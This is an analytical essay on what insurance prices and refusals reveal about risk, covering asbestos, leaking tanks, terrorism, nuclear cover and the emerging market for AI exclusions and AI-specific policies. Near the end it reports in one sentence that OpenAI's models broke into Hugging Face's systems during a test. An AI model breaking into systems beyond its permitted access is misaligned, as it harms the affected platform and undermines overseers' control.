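Comparisons within one insurer's price list are more reliable than these absolute probabilities. In the Californian example, a business in the most hazardous class pays 2.4 times as much as one in the least hazardous. If the insurer sets every price by adding the same percentage to expected losses, it expects 2.4 times the losses from the more hazardous business, whether that percentage is 10 or 200. Some cyber insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, which shows that they expected losses to rise steeply with revenue. Comparisons between industries are less useful, because insurers defined the industries differently and disagreed about which was riskiest.

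This kind of ranking fails when loads differ between risks. In the surveys of actuaries, ambiguity raised prices proportionally more for rarer losses. A familiar risk and an unfamiliar one can therefore carry the same premium even though the insurer expects much larger claims from the familiar one. Ranking fire, terrorism and AI by price would partly rank them by how ambiguous they are.

Comparing an insurer's prices over time also cancels out any load that stays constant. Three of the cyber insurers filed new prices for a policy they already sold, so differences in wording between companies don't affect the comparison. One cut its price by more than 40% after nine years, another made a sharp cut in 2018, and the third raised its price slightly. Those changes could reflect the insurers' own claims experience, but new competitors were also entering the market. Chicago's premium is an extreme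 case of this problem, because beliefs and capital changed in the same week. A change in price is most informative when the supply of capital and the number of competitors have stayed about the same.

Estimates of absolute probability are most reliable in the middle of the distribution, where losses are large enough to matter but still within the limits insurers sell. An ordinary error in the assumed load changes those estimates by a factor of two or three. In the tail, the choice of curve changed the estimated chance of a $100 million cyber loss from 1 in 8,700 to almost zero, and the method of solving two equations changed the estimated value of the nuclear cap by a factor of 400.

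A premium puts a ceiling on the probability that an insurer assigns to a loss that uses up the whole policy. If the insurer does not intend to lose money, that probability can be no higher than the premium divided by the policy limit. The nuclear insurers charged $280,000 for $160 million of cover, which gives at most 1 in 571 a year. Their price did not depend on how far the damage might exceed $160 million, because they would pay $160 million whether it came to $200 million or $200 billion.

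## Refusals as warnings: the record with earlier new risks

When an insurer refuses a risk, there is no premium from which an outsider can estimate the danger. The refusal can still be evidence of danger, but only if insurers refuse dangerous risks more often than safe ones.

Imagine 1,000 new risks, of which 100 will go on to cause serious losses. If insurers refuse 90% of the dangerous risks and 70% of the safe ones, they turn away 90 dangerous risks and 630 safe ones. Only 90 of the 720 refusals then concern something dangerous. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to just 12.5% on hearing of a refusal. In general:

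odds of danger after a refusal = odds before × (share of dangerous risks refused ÷ share of safe risks refused)

With these figures, a refusal raises the odds of danger by a factor of about 1.3. The same insurers accept 10 dangerous risks and 270 safe ones, so an acceptance lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 3.6%. When insurers refuse most new things, an acceptance is stronger evidence than a refusal, provided they have examined what they are accepting.

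Nobody has measured the 70%, but there are reasons to expect a high figure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses Berliner's 1982 list into six conditions for insuring a risk. The loss must happen by chance, the insurer must be able to assess its probability and size, losses must be independent, the largest possible loss must have a limit, both sides must find the premium acceptable, and the customer must not cause the loss deliberately. Only the premium condition depends much on how likely the loss is, so a new technology can fail most of the others and still be quite safe.

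Insurers may also refuse because a regulator forbids the price they want. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* describes how State Farm asked Florida for a 67% increase in home premiums in December 2008, was turned down, and announced that it would stop offering home cover there. It returned on a limited basis in 2014. In California, a 1985 law required home insurers to offer earthquake cover too. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, as many as 90% of them stopped or restricted sales of new home policies. They were worried about earthquakes, but a family that could not insure its house against fire might have concluded that fires had become more dangerous.

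### Asbestos workers and leaking tanks

Life insurers were right to treat asbestos work as dangerous. In a bulletin on lung disease in dusty trades, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918) reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry".

"Assumed" was a fair description, because the Prudential, a large American life insurer, had recorded only 13 deaths of asbestos workers by 1914. Three were from tuberculosis, the disease that most worried investigators of dusty work. That share, 23%, was lower than the 27% across all the trades exposed to mineral dust and the 34% among marble and stone workers. The company therefore had no reason, from its own figures, to single out asbestos.

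British evidence was more alarming. A factory inspector reported in 1910 that five workers with tuberculosis had died in five years at an asbestos-weaving factory with fewer than 40 workers. That is at least 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year. Among working men in England and Wales, the tuberculosis death rate did not exceed about 3 per 1,000 in any age group. The inspector had gone there after a tip from the registrar-general, so the factory was probably among the worst. The Bureau did not say whether North American insurers knew of the report.

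Asbestos went on to kill very large numbers of workers, so this refusal was a warning that deserved attention. But the American industry was small, and insurers lost few customers by declining its workers. With so little to lose, they might also have declined people who worked with a harmless dust on equally thin suspicion. If so, an outsider in 1918 should have given the refusal little weight.

Liability insurers missed the same danger. They covered companies that made and used asbestos, and the claims on those policies surprised them decades later, in the crisis of the 1980s. Either the liability underwriters did not hear what the life insurers suspected, or they were not persuaded by it.

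Insurers' reluctance to cover underground storage tanks was a second warning that proved correct, though a less impressive one because it came from not knowing the risk. The United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks of petroleum and hazardous chemicals, and few insurers would cover leaks from them. At congressional hearings in 1983 and 1984, the president of an insurance consulting firm explained that "it is an unknown risk and we really don't know what to expect" (quoted by Kunreuther and colleagues).

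The government estimated that at least a quarter of the tanks were leaking, which implies at least 375,000 leaks. A small leak cost about $7,500 to clean up, so even if every leak had been small, the bill would have been about $2.8 billion. Leaks that caused major damage could cost over $1 million each.

The insurers had not discovered any of this. A test cost about $1,000, which many owners, particularly small businesses, did not want to pay. An insurer that sold cover without testing would have attracted owners who suspected a leak, and a tank that is already leaking is no longer a matter of chance. The same kind of ignorance made reinsurers decline in the surveys of the 1990s. The refusals coincided with a real danger mainly because neither insurers nor owners had checked for leaks.

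States then set up their own funds, which by one estimate charged about 10% of the commercial price for similar cover. Insurers may have been overcharging tenfold, but the low charge could equally have been a subsidy, because taxes on gasoline distributors also paid for the funds.

### Terrorism cover before September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in standard business policies for almost no extra charge, even after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. According to the Federalist Society's *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?*, they also set aside no reserves for it because they did not consider it a significant risk.

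Colodny Fass' *The God Clause and the Reinsurance Industry* quotes Newhouse, a reinsurance broker at Guy Carpenter, on how the World Trade Center towers had looked to insurers. An insurer covering 40 office firms across both towers would have expected a loss involving at most six or eight of them, because fires had historically not spread beyond about six floors. When both towers fell, the loss involved all 40. Guy Carpenter itself had 750 employees on six floors of the south tower.

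The attacks cost insurers over $30 billion, and anyone reassured by their earlier willingness to cover terrorism would have been badly wrong. Insurers covered terrorism whether or not it was dangerous, so the two refusal rates in the test were equal and the insurers' behaviour carried no information about the danger.

Cyberattacks later exposed a similar gap. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, insurers realised that property policies written without hacking in mind might have to pay for the damage it caused. Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state, by 2020, whether they covered cyber losses. In both cases policies lacked an exclusion because insurers had not thought about the risk, but outsiders could easily have concluded that insurers had considered it and were not worried.

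### Terrorism cover afterwards

When reinsurers withdrew after the attacks, most insurers stopped covering terrorism too. PropertyCasualty360's *Terrorism Cover* (2002) lists three reasons they gave: they had no credible loss history, they could not model "the acts of madmen", and the possible losses were enormous. All three would have been true even if another attack had been very unlikely.

The refusals were also less independent than they looked. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) report that 45 states had agreed by early 2002. When hundreds of insurers attached that exclusion, their refusals mostly reflected one organisation's decision.

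The New Orleans airport kept looking for insurance, and its director of aviation described the results to Congress on October 24, 2001. *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) reproduces the figures. The last column shows the premium divided by the limit.

| When | Terrorism cover offered | Annual premium | Premium ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2001 | $300 million, with other risks included | $321,000 | 0.11% |
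| After September 20 | None | – | – |
| A short while later | $50 million | $450,000 | 0.90% |
| Soon after that | $50 million | Just over $300,000 | Just over 0.60% |
| Week of October 24 | A further $100 million | $573,000 | 0.57% |

In about a month, the airport went from being refused coverage to choosing among offers, without any federal support. Letters containing anthrax were arriving at newsrooms and Senate offices during those weeks, so the news had not become more reassuring. The insurers had presumably worked out what they could charge and how much they could afford to lose. The September refusal is the closest thing to a false alarm in this history, because insurers reversed it before any evidence about the danger could have come in.

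Insurers also had a reason to call terrorism uninsurable, because they were asking Congress to share the losses. In written testimony that October, an industry representative called the peril "not quantifiable and therefore not insurable", but in the spoken version said it was not quantifiable "at this stage". Bougen could not determine whether the difference reflected pressure from legislators or real uncertainty. One legislator worried aloud that the industry "might be taking advantage of us".

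At the end of 2002, Congress agreed to provide a federal backstop of up to $100 billion. Bougen found that terrorism cover then became a lucrative line of business. Yet in July 2005, an industry representative who wanted the programme extended still called terrorism "an uninsurable event for all practical and theoretical purposes". NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, has also described extreme risks in general as uninsurable through conventional markets. These statements may be sincere, but the industry stands to gain if the government believes them. A refusal to sell cover is somewhat better evidence, because the insurer gives up a premium.

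### Government backing and quiet years

The 2002 law makes it harder to judge whether the refusals were justified, because it required American insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover on the same terms as cover for other risks. From then on, an offer showed only that the insurer was obeying the law, and the price of cover reflected the government's promise to pay for the worst losses.

The United States went the next two decades without another attack on that scale. If the annual chance of one had been 1 in 10, the probability of going 20 years without one would have been about 12%. At 1 in 50 it would have been 67%, and at 1 in 500 it would have been 96%. The absence of an attack is therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but it barely distinguishes moderate estimates from low ones. Better airport security may also have reduced the danger, in which case the insurers of 2001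 could have been right about the risk they faced then.

Nuclear liability has had a government backstop since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers covered only the smaller accidents, up to $95 million in 1973, and the claims from Three Mile Island were well within that limit.

In over 4,000 reactor-years of operation, no American nuclear accident has caused losses large enough to reach the part insurers refused to cover. That record rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate much above one such accident per 1,300 reactor-years, but not a rate of one per 5,000. Abroad, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each did more damage than any private policy would have covered, so insurers were right that such losses could happen. But they would probably have refused to cover a loss that could bankrupt them almost regardless of its probability, so their refusal is weak evidence of how often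 to expect one.

The government's charges for nuclear cover are no more informative. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the fee for a plant was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed amount. Operators of plants of the same size therefore paid the same fee, however carefully they ran them.

The record of federal flood insurance in the United States supports one of private insurers' reasons for refusing flood cover but leaves another unsettled. After the Mississippi floods of 1927, insurers came to believe that only people in danger would buy flood cover, that few of them would pay what it cost, and that a large flood could ruin an insurer. Their refusal revealed no new hazard, because people already knew that rivers flood. The federal government began selling flood insurance in 1968, and relatively few homeowners bought it even at subsidised prices, which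 supports the insurers' doubts about demand. The programme has also borrowed nearly $27 billion from the Treasury to pay claims, but it charged many customers too little from the start, so its debts do not show whether a private insurer could have made money at full price.

A refusal can also prompt people to make an activity safer. If that prevents the losses, a good warning may look like a false alarm in hindsight. After insurers declined to cover the tanks, federal rules required owners to install leak detection and protect the tanks from corrosion. Tetley, the general manager of British Nuclear Insurers, wrote to the trade paper Insurance Times that awareness of what a catastrophic accident would do had driven steady improvements in nuclear safety. He was defending his own industry, but the mechanism is plausible.

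### Ulrich Beck and his critics

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck saw private insurers' refusal to cover an activity as a sign of a danger beyond society's control. Sørensen's *Ulrich Beck* (2018) puts risks that nobody can calculate, and therefore nobody can insure, at the centre of Beck's theory. In this account, industrial societies had learned to live with accidents because they could count them and compensate the victims, but their own success then produced dangers they could not handle this way.

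Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, identifies three features of these dangers. Their causes and effects spread across borders and generations, and through chains of events too long for anyone to assign responsibility. Their consequences are incalculable because they depend on things that scientists do not know. And no payment could make up for them, as with an irreversible change in the climate or an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Following the French philosopher François Ewald, Beck argues that societies then stop relying on compensation and try to prevent disasters that have not been proven possible.

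In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, the sociologists Ericson and Doyle (2004) examined terrorism insurance after 2001. They found that the insurance system compensated the losses of September 11 reasonably well. Insurers and the government then rearranged the market so that terrorism cover continued in many places. Ericson and Doyle concluded that this evidence challenged many of Beck's claims about insurability.

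Their objection applies beyond terrorism. In *Uncertain Business*, Doyle and Ericson studied insurance against premature death, disability, earthquake and terrorism, and found uncertainty in all four. Scientific data were sometimes missing or contradictory, and insurers sometimes ignored data they had. If insurers routinely sell cover without being able to calculate the risk, incalculability cannot be why they refuse. A harsher reply, *Against Beck* (2006), argues that Beck did not understand some basics of the insurance business.

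Bougen examined the congressional debates on terrorism for each of Beck's three features. Insurers called their estimates guesswork but still used them to set prices. They dealt with the spread of losses by varying prices and limiting what they covered. Legislators considered compensation worthwhile even though it could not undo an attack, because so much business depended on insurance.

The critics are right that insurers can work with much less knowledge than Beck supposed, but their evidence is weaker on the largest losses. Ericson and Doyle themselves describe the government as the ultimate risk manager, and Beck had already conceded in 2002 that businesses, insurers and states would negotiate over how to share the costs of terrorism, which is roughly what happened. The New Orleans offers show that insurers would sell some cover without federal help, but the airport ended up with offers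 for half its previous limit.

Both sides tend to ask whether a danger is insurable, but for nuclear power that question has no yes-or-no answer. Insurers covered the first $95 million of damage from a reactor and refused the rest. By Beck's criterion, the reactor was out of control only once damage passed $95 million. That limit depended on how much capital the insurers would put at risk, and it rose in later years.

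Ericson and Doyle's findings also make it less reassuring when insurers agree to cover something. In the worked example, acceptance looked like fairly strong evidence of safety because the example assumed that insurers could partly tell safe risks from dangerous ones. An insurer that goes by intuition or hopes for a windfall profit may accept a dangerous risk about as readily as a safe one.

### The refusals that nobody remembers

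These cases can't supply the two refusal rates the test needs, because they aren't a random sample. People remember a refusal if a disaster followed or if the refusal itself was striking. They rarely write about an insurer that turned down a harmless risk, and almost never about an insurer that covered one.

The effect could be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 risks, insurers refused 90 dangerous ones and 630 safe ones. If historians record half of the refusals that losses followed but only 5% of the rest, their books will contain 45 refusals of dangerous risks and about 32 of safe ones. A reader would conclude that nearly 60% of refused risks turn out to be dangerous, when the true figure is 12.5%.

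The asbestos case is probably remembered because the danger proved real. In *Issues in Asbestos Disease Compensation*, Spatz, a safety director for a boilermakers' union, cites the 1918 bulletin in an account of how the danger came to light. If asbestos had been harmless, few people would have had a reason to look up one sentence about life insurers in a long government report on dust. Insurers may have mistakenly declined many other trades that year for equally vague reasons.

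A fair test would start from a list of risks drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. A life insurer's old underwriting manual might show every occupation it accepted or declined, and researchers could compare how long workers in each lived. For newer risks, they could take all the exclusions that insurers filed with one state in a single year and look for losses a decade or two later, both from the excluded activities and from new activities that insurers still covered. Reliably telling a refusal rate of 90% from one of 70% takes about 60 dangerous risks and 60 safe ones, but the history of new risks offers only a handful of well-documented cases.

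## What insurers have done about AI

American insurers began asking regulators for permission to exclude generative AI from their policies in the second half of 2025. A year later they had made thousands of these filings, though few people knew how many policies contained the new clauses. A smaller group of insurers had started to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Both groups were responding to the problem that most business insurance never mentions AI but may cover it anyway.

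### Cover that nobody meant to sell

A company usually holds several policies that could pay for damage done by AI. General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone, damages their property or defames them. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays for claims over faulty advice or services, and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against the company's managers. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that a D&O policy may pay if investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, and that a cyber or property policy may cover the lost business if an AI logistics platform fails and halts deliveries.

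The insurer Chubb tells customers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that many AI incidents will "present as familiar claims", such as fraud, negligent advice, defamation, discrimination or bodily injury. The best-known cases fit that description. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, at a cost of C$812. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when fraudsters used an AI clone of an executive on a video call. Google faces a $110 million defamation suit over false statements in its AI search summaries that a state attorney general was suing a solar company.

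It can be hard to tell which policy should pay. According to Leung and colleagues, AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to inflict it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. After a fraud like the one against Arup, one policy might pay for the investigation, while the wording of another determines whether the company gets the stolen money back.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover. The figure can only be rough, because the paper also reports that many insurers don't know how exposed they are and don't ask. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover for AI agents. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, agrees that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite,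 or price AI risks".

### Three standard exclusions and a broader one

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose terrorism exclusion spread across the country after September 2001, published standard AI exclusions in July 2025. ISO belongs to the data company Verisk. Insurers could attach the new clauses to general liability policies from January 2026, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three versions:

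- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could interpret this wording very broadly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

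W. R. Berkley wrote a broader clause, which the industry calls an absolute exclusion. The clause, as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Because of the word "alleged", Berkley could refuse a claim even if the plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues divided AI risks into 55 types and judged that one of Berkley's forms excluded 39 of them. They counted only three for the ISO forms, but they read those forms narrowly and expect them to exclude more in practice.

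Besides asking for permission, Berkley has applied absolute AI exclusions to its D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability products, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan.

AIG and Great American made the other two filings in the news story that Wilkins read as a warning. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase over time. It has since said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Less is known about Great American's exclusion, because insurers' own forms are not always public.

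### Permission and use

The best count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Monthly supporting filings peaked at 413 in February.

These records are state-level filings, so one insurer can account for dozens of them. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers each filed a single form in all 50 states, they would produce 3,000 records, so the total doesn't require even hundreds of separate decisions.

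A filing "in force" allows an insurer to attach the exclusion, but the insurer may never do so. Rosanes (2026) put policies in the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but cited the same 2,369 records as in the count reported a month earlier. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought its extent would stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) was telling brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

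Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to reporting by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Permission is easy to get and useful to have, so an insurer with no particular fear of AI might still file. But an insurer that uses the exclusion may lose customers to one that doesn't. McMullin thinks that pressure will make some insurers hesitate, and that others will charge extra for AI instead of excluding it.

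Excluding AI can also let an insurer keep covering a customer's other risks. Lam argues that without an exclusion, an underwriter worried about AI "might just walk away" from the customer. Verisk wrote the exclusion forms, so it has an interest in making this argument, but an insurer that excludes AI risks from a builder's policy does still cover falls, fires and collapsed walls.

### Policies that name AI

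Affirmative cover is growing from a small base. The table shows some of the products that CSIS and Leung et al. describe. A dash means neither source gives a limit.

| Seller and start date | What it covers | Highest limit | Conditions or intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure (2018) | An AI system performing worse than promised | – | Insurer and customer agree on a measure, such as an error rate |
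| AXA XL, addition to cyber policies (October 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | – | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Armilla (April 2025) | Poor performance, false outputs, regulatory violations | $25 million | Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis back the policies |
| AIUC (July 2025) | Failures of AI agents | $50 million | Tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
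| Testudo (January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI | – | Medium and large companies that use it |

Insurers are most comfortable covering AI systems they can inspect. Munich Re covers an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AIUC's standard requires AI agents to pass tests every quarter. AXA XL's cover excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, although they are the most numerous potential customers and the least able to check the model themselves.

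Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sold. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026, and HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance before they offer terms. These developments support the argument made by the insurance scholars Abraham and Sharkey in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

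Leung and colleagues list coverage limits for some products but premiums for none. Trout and colleagues call the products expensive and often narrow. Woods and colleagues calculated rough implied probabilities for cyber cover from public rate filings, but an outsider can't do the same for any of the listed policies without a premium.

Two attempts to map the whole market differed widely on how much AI risk insurers exclude. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, checked 14 categories of AI risk against eight ordinary kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations (80%) as excluded. Leung and colleagues checked their 55 risks against 26 products and exclusions. Among the 461 combinations where insurers had taken a visible position, they excluded only about 20% and covered 53%.

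Both percentages depend on what the researchers included. The Geneva Association's grid has many cells where nobody would expect cover, since an employment policy isn't meant to pay for a patent dispute. Leung and colleagues' grid includes 14 products designed to cover AI, so it was bound to show more cover. They also counted a risk as covered if the seller named it in publicity, whatever the contract's terms, and they call their figure an upper bound. Neither grid weights its cells by how much cover insurers sell.

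### What AI developers can buy

The companies that build the largest models need more cover than these products offer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported limit, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. CSIS says Anthropic was also considering using investors' money for future settlements.

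We don't know whether insurers refused to sell OpenAI more than $300 million of cover or asked a price it would not pay. Aon blamed a shortage of capacity. Anthropic's settlement also doesn't show that an insurer turned the company down. A company may pay a claim itself because its policies never covered copyright or because it bought too little cover.

Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost a $1 billion lawsuit, it would pay with its own money unless the captive had bought reinsurance. A captive therefore adds little to the insurance market's capacity.

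Developers also limit their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty answer can recover at most $200,000, which leaves $4.8 million for the firm or its insurer. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to protect customers against infringement claims. For most other harms, these contracts pass the cost of a model's defects to thousands of businesses and their insurers.

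### The reasons insurers give

Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the Financial Times that the output of large language models was still too unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Underwriters may also be unable to examine the newest systems. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 analysis that restricted releases and outdated public benchmarks left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

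Insurers also complain that they lack claims data. The few known losses run from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so an average would mean little. Insurers can normally solve this problem by waiting for more claims, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so claims from two years ago may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

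Insurers also don't know who will be liable. Trout and colleagues expect courts to work out, case by case, what counts as reasonable care in using AI. The European Union might have settled some of this by statute, but in 2025 it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Legal uncertainty also helped cause the liability crisis of the 1980s.

The fourth reason is that AI losses may be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at a single company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Three providers hold more than 80% of the business market for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the losses that accumulate across many insurers when one such model fails. Even Trout and colleagues,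 who want insurers to sell much more AI cover, recommend excluding failures of the underlying model for now. They add that this exclusion is hard to apply, because without good technical records nobody can tell a model's error from a customer's mistake in setting it up.

None of these four reasons is that insurers think losses are likely. AIG came closer when it said that claims will increase, and the three insurers' filings also warned of liabilities in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Litigation data support AIG's prediction. Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. But lawsuits would increase as more businesses used AI even if each use became safer, and their number doesn't show how much insurers will pay.

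The Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers gives some support to the reason CSIS emphasises, that insurers don't know how their customers use AI. Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, tended to be more interested in buying cover, which is a sign of adverse selection.

### Setting a limit without a probability

Gen Re's example from August 2026 shows what an insurer can do about correlation. A sub-limit of $100,000 cuts the worst case for 4,000 policyholders with the same compromised coding assistant from $8 billion to $400 million, against $150 million of annual premium. The sub-limit looks like a convenient round number, but it follows from the insurer's reinsurance. If the reinsurance stops at 300% of premium, the largest sub-limit that keeps the year's losses within it is:

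sub-limit = (300% × premiums − ordinary losses) ÷ policyholders who share the supplier

An insurer can calculate the sub-limit without estimating any probability. With the example's figures, it is ($450 million − $50 million) ÷ 4,000, or $100,000. If 8,000 policyholders used the assistant, the sub-limit would have to fall to $50,000.

The cost of capital explains why the insurer doesn't simply charge more. At the 10% annual cost used in earlier examples, holding the full $8 billion would cost $800 million a year, or $80,000 for each of its 10,000 customers, who currently pay $15,000. With the sub-limit, the capital would cost $4,000 per customer. If the chance of a compromise were 0.1% a year, the expected loss without a sub-limit would be only $800 per customer.

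Gen Re sells reinsurance, so it gains when the insurers it covers limit their own losses, but in this case the insurer would gain far more. A reinsurer that takes half of the premiums and half of the losses, up to the cap of 300% of its premiums, would receive $75 million and pay at most $225 million. Without the sub-limit, the insurer would be left with about $7.8 billion of losses.

This protection cuts each customer's cover by 95% in a shared event, even a small one. The industry's model wording counts an event as widespread if it affects five outside computer systems, though insurers can change that number. If those systems belonged to five of Gen Re's imaginary policyholders, paying their full limits would cost $10 million, which the insurer could easily afford. The clause would still cut each customer's cover from $2 million to $100,000.

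Lloyd's already requires stand-alone cyber policies to exclude one kind of catastrophe, attacks backed by a state. Insurers can use model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association for this exclusion.

### A calm survey and an industry in retreat

Trout and colleagues write that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters believe their policyholders manage AI risk adequately. They contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, and conclude that underwriters probably underestimate the danger.

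The first figure comes from a survey that the Lloyd's Market Association ran in mid-2025 and published in January 2026. In 45% of responses, underwriters called customers' precautions adequate to keep the risk acceptable in most cases. In another 37%, they called them adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18% they called them inadequate. So "nearly half" understates the confidence they expressed, since 82% of responses were favourable.

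That confidence rests on little evidence. The association received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, spread over a list of 65 hypothetical losses. It analysed only the four losses that had at least six responses. The published percentages imply that 19 people answered about faulty professional advice, 11 about injuries in self-driving cars, eight about computer downtime and six about product recalls. Many respondents found the questions difficult because they had no claims data and often didn't know whether a customer used AI.

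On average, respondents rated faulty advice, car injuries and downtime as plausible, and a recall of products designed or made by AI as highly unlikely. Faulty advice worried them most, and 58% thought a loss from it might use up the whole policy limit. The association found "only a modest degree of concern", though in 86% of responses, they expected customers to use more AI within two or three years.

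The comparison with Deloitte's survey is weaker than Trout and colleagues suggest. Both surveys could be accurate, because an accounting firm may have no mature system for governing autonomous agents and still check its AI-drafted tax advice carefully.

In September 2026, a year after the association collected its last responses, CSIS described insurers as retreating from AI risks. Timing may explain some of the difference, since AI agents became much more capable in between. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. CSIS presents ISO's plan for a new exclusion covering AI agents as part of the market's reaction to such incidents. But on July 10, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, ISO confirmed that it was drafting the exclusion, so this incident can't have prompted it.

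The two accounts also cover different markets. The survey covered specialist underwriters in London, while CSIS mostly describes standard American liability insurance, where insurers know less about each customer. CSIS wants the federal government to support AI insurance, including with a backstop for catastrophic losses, and evidence that insurers are retreating strengthens its case. But it also reports developments that weaken that case, namely the new affirmative products and AIG's decision not to use its exclusion for now.

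The association's survey asked how much of a typical policy limit a single loss might consume, and most respondents thought the damage would be moderate. It did not ask what would happen if the same model failed for thousands of policyholders in the same week. An underwriter could therefore expect moderate damage from a single loss and still vote for an exclusion without contradiction.

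## What AI insurance can and cannot reveal about catastrophe

Suppose an insurer sells an AI developer a policy with a $100 million limit and estimates a 0.1% annual chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The pure premium for that risk is $100,000 a year whether the loss would do $100 million of damage or $10 trillion, because the insurer pays $100 million either way. Better data or calmer underwriters would not make the premium reflect damage above the limit.

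News of a possible catastrophe barely changes the premium either. Suppose the 0.1% covers only ordinary accidents, and the insurer then learns of a separate disaster that has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage to the world rises by $1 billion a year, but the premium rises by only $10,000, or 10%. An outsider wouldn't notice that increase, because in the audit that Kahneman described, two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by 55%.

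A developer also loses its financial incentive to limit further harm once the damages are enough to bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills a million people, causing damages that would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. An insurer loses this incentive sooner, because its losses are capped at the policy limit.

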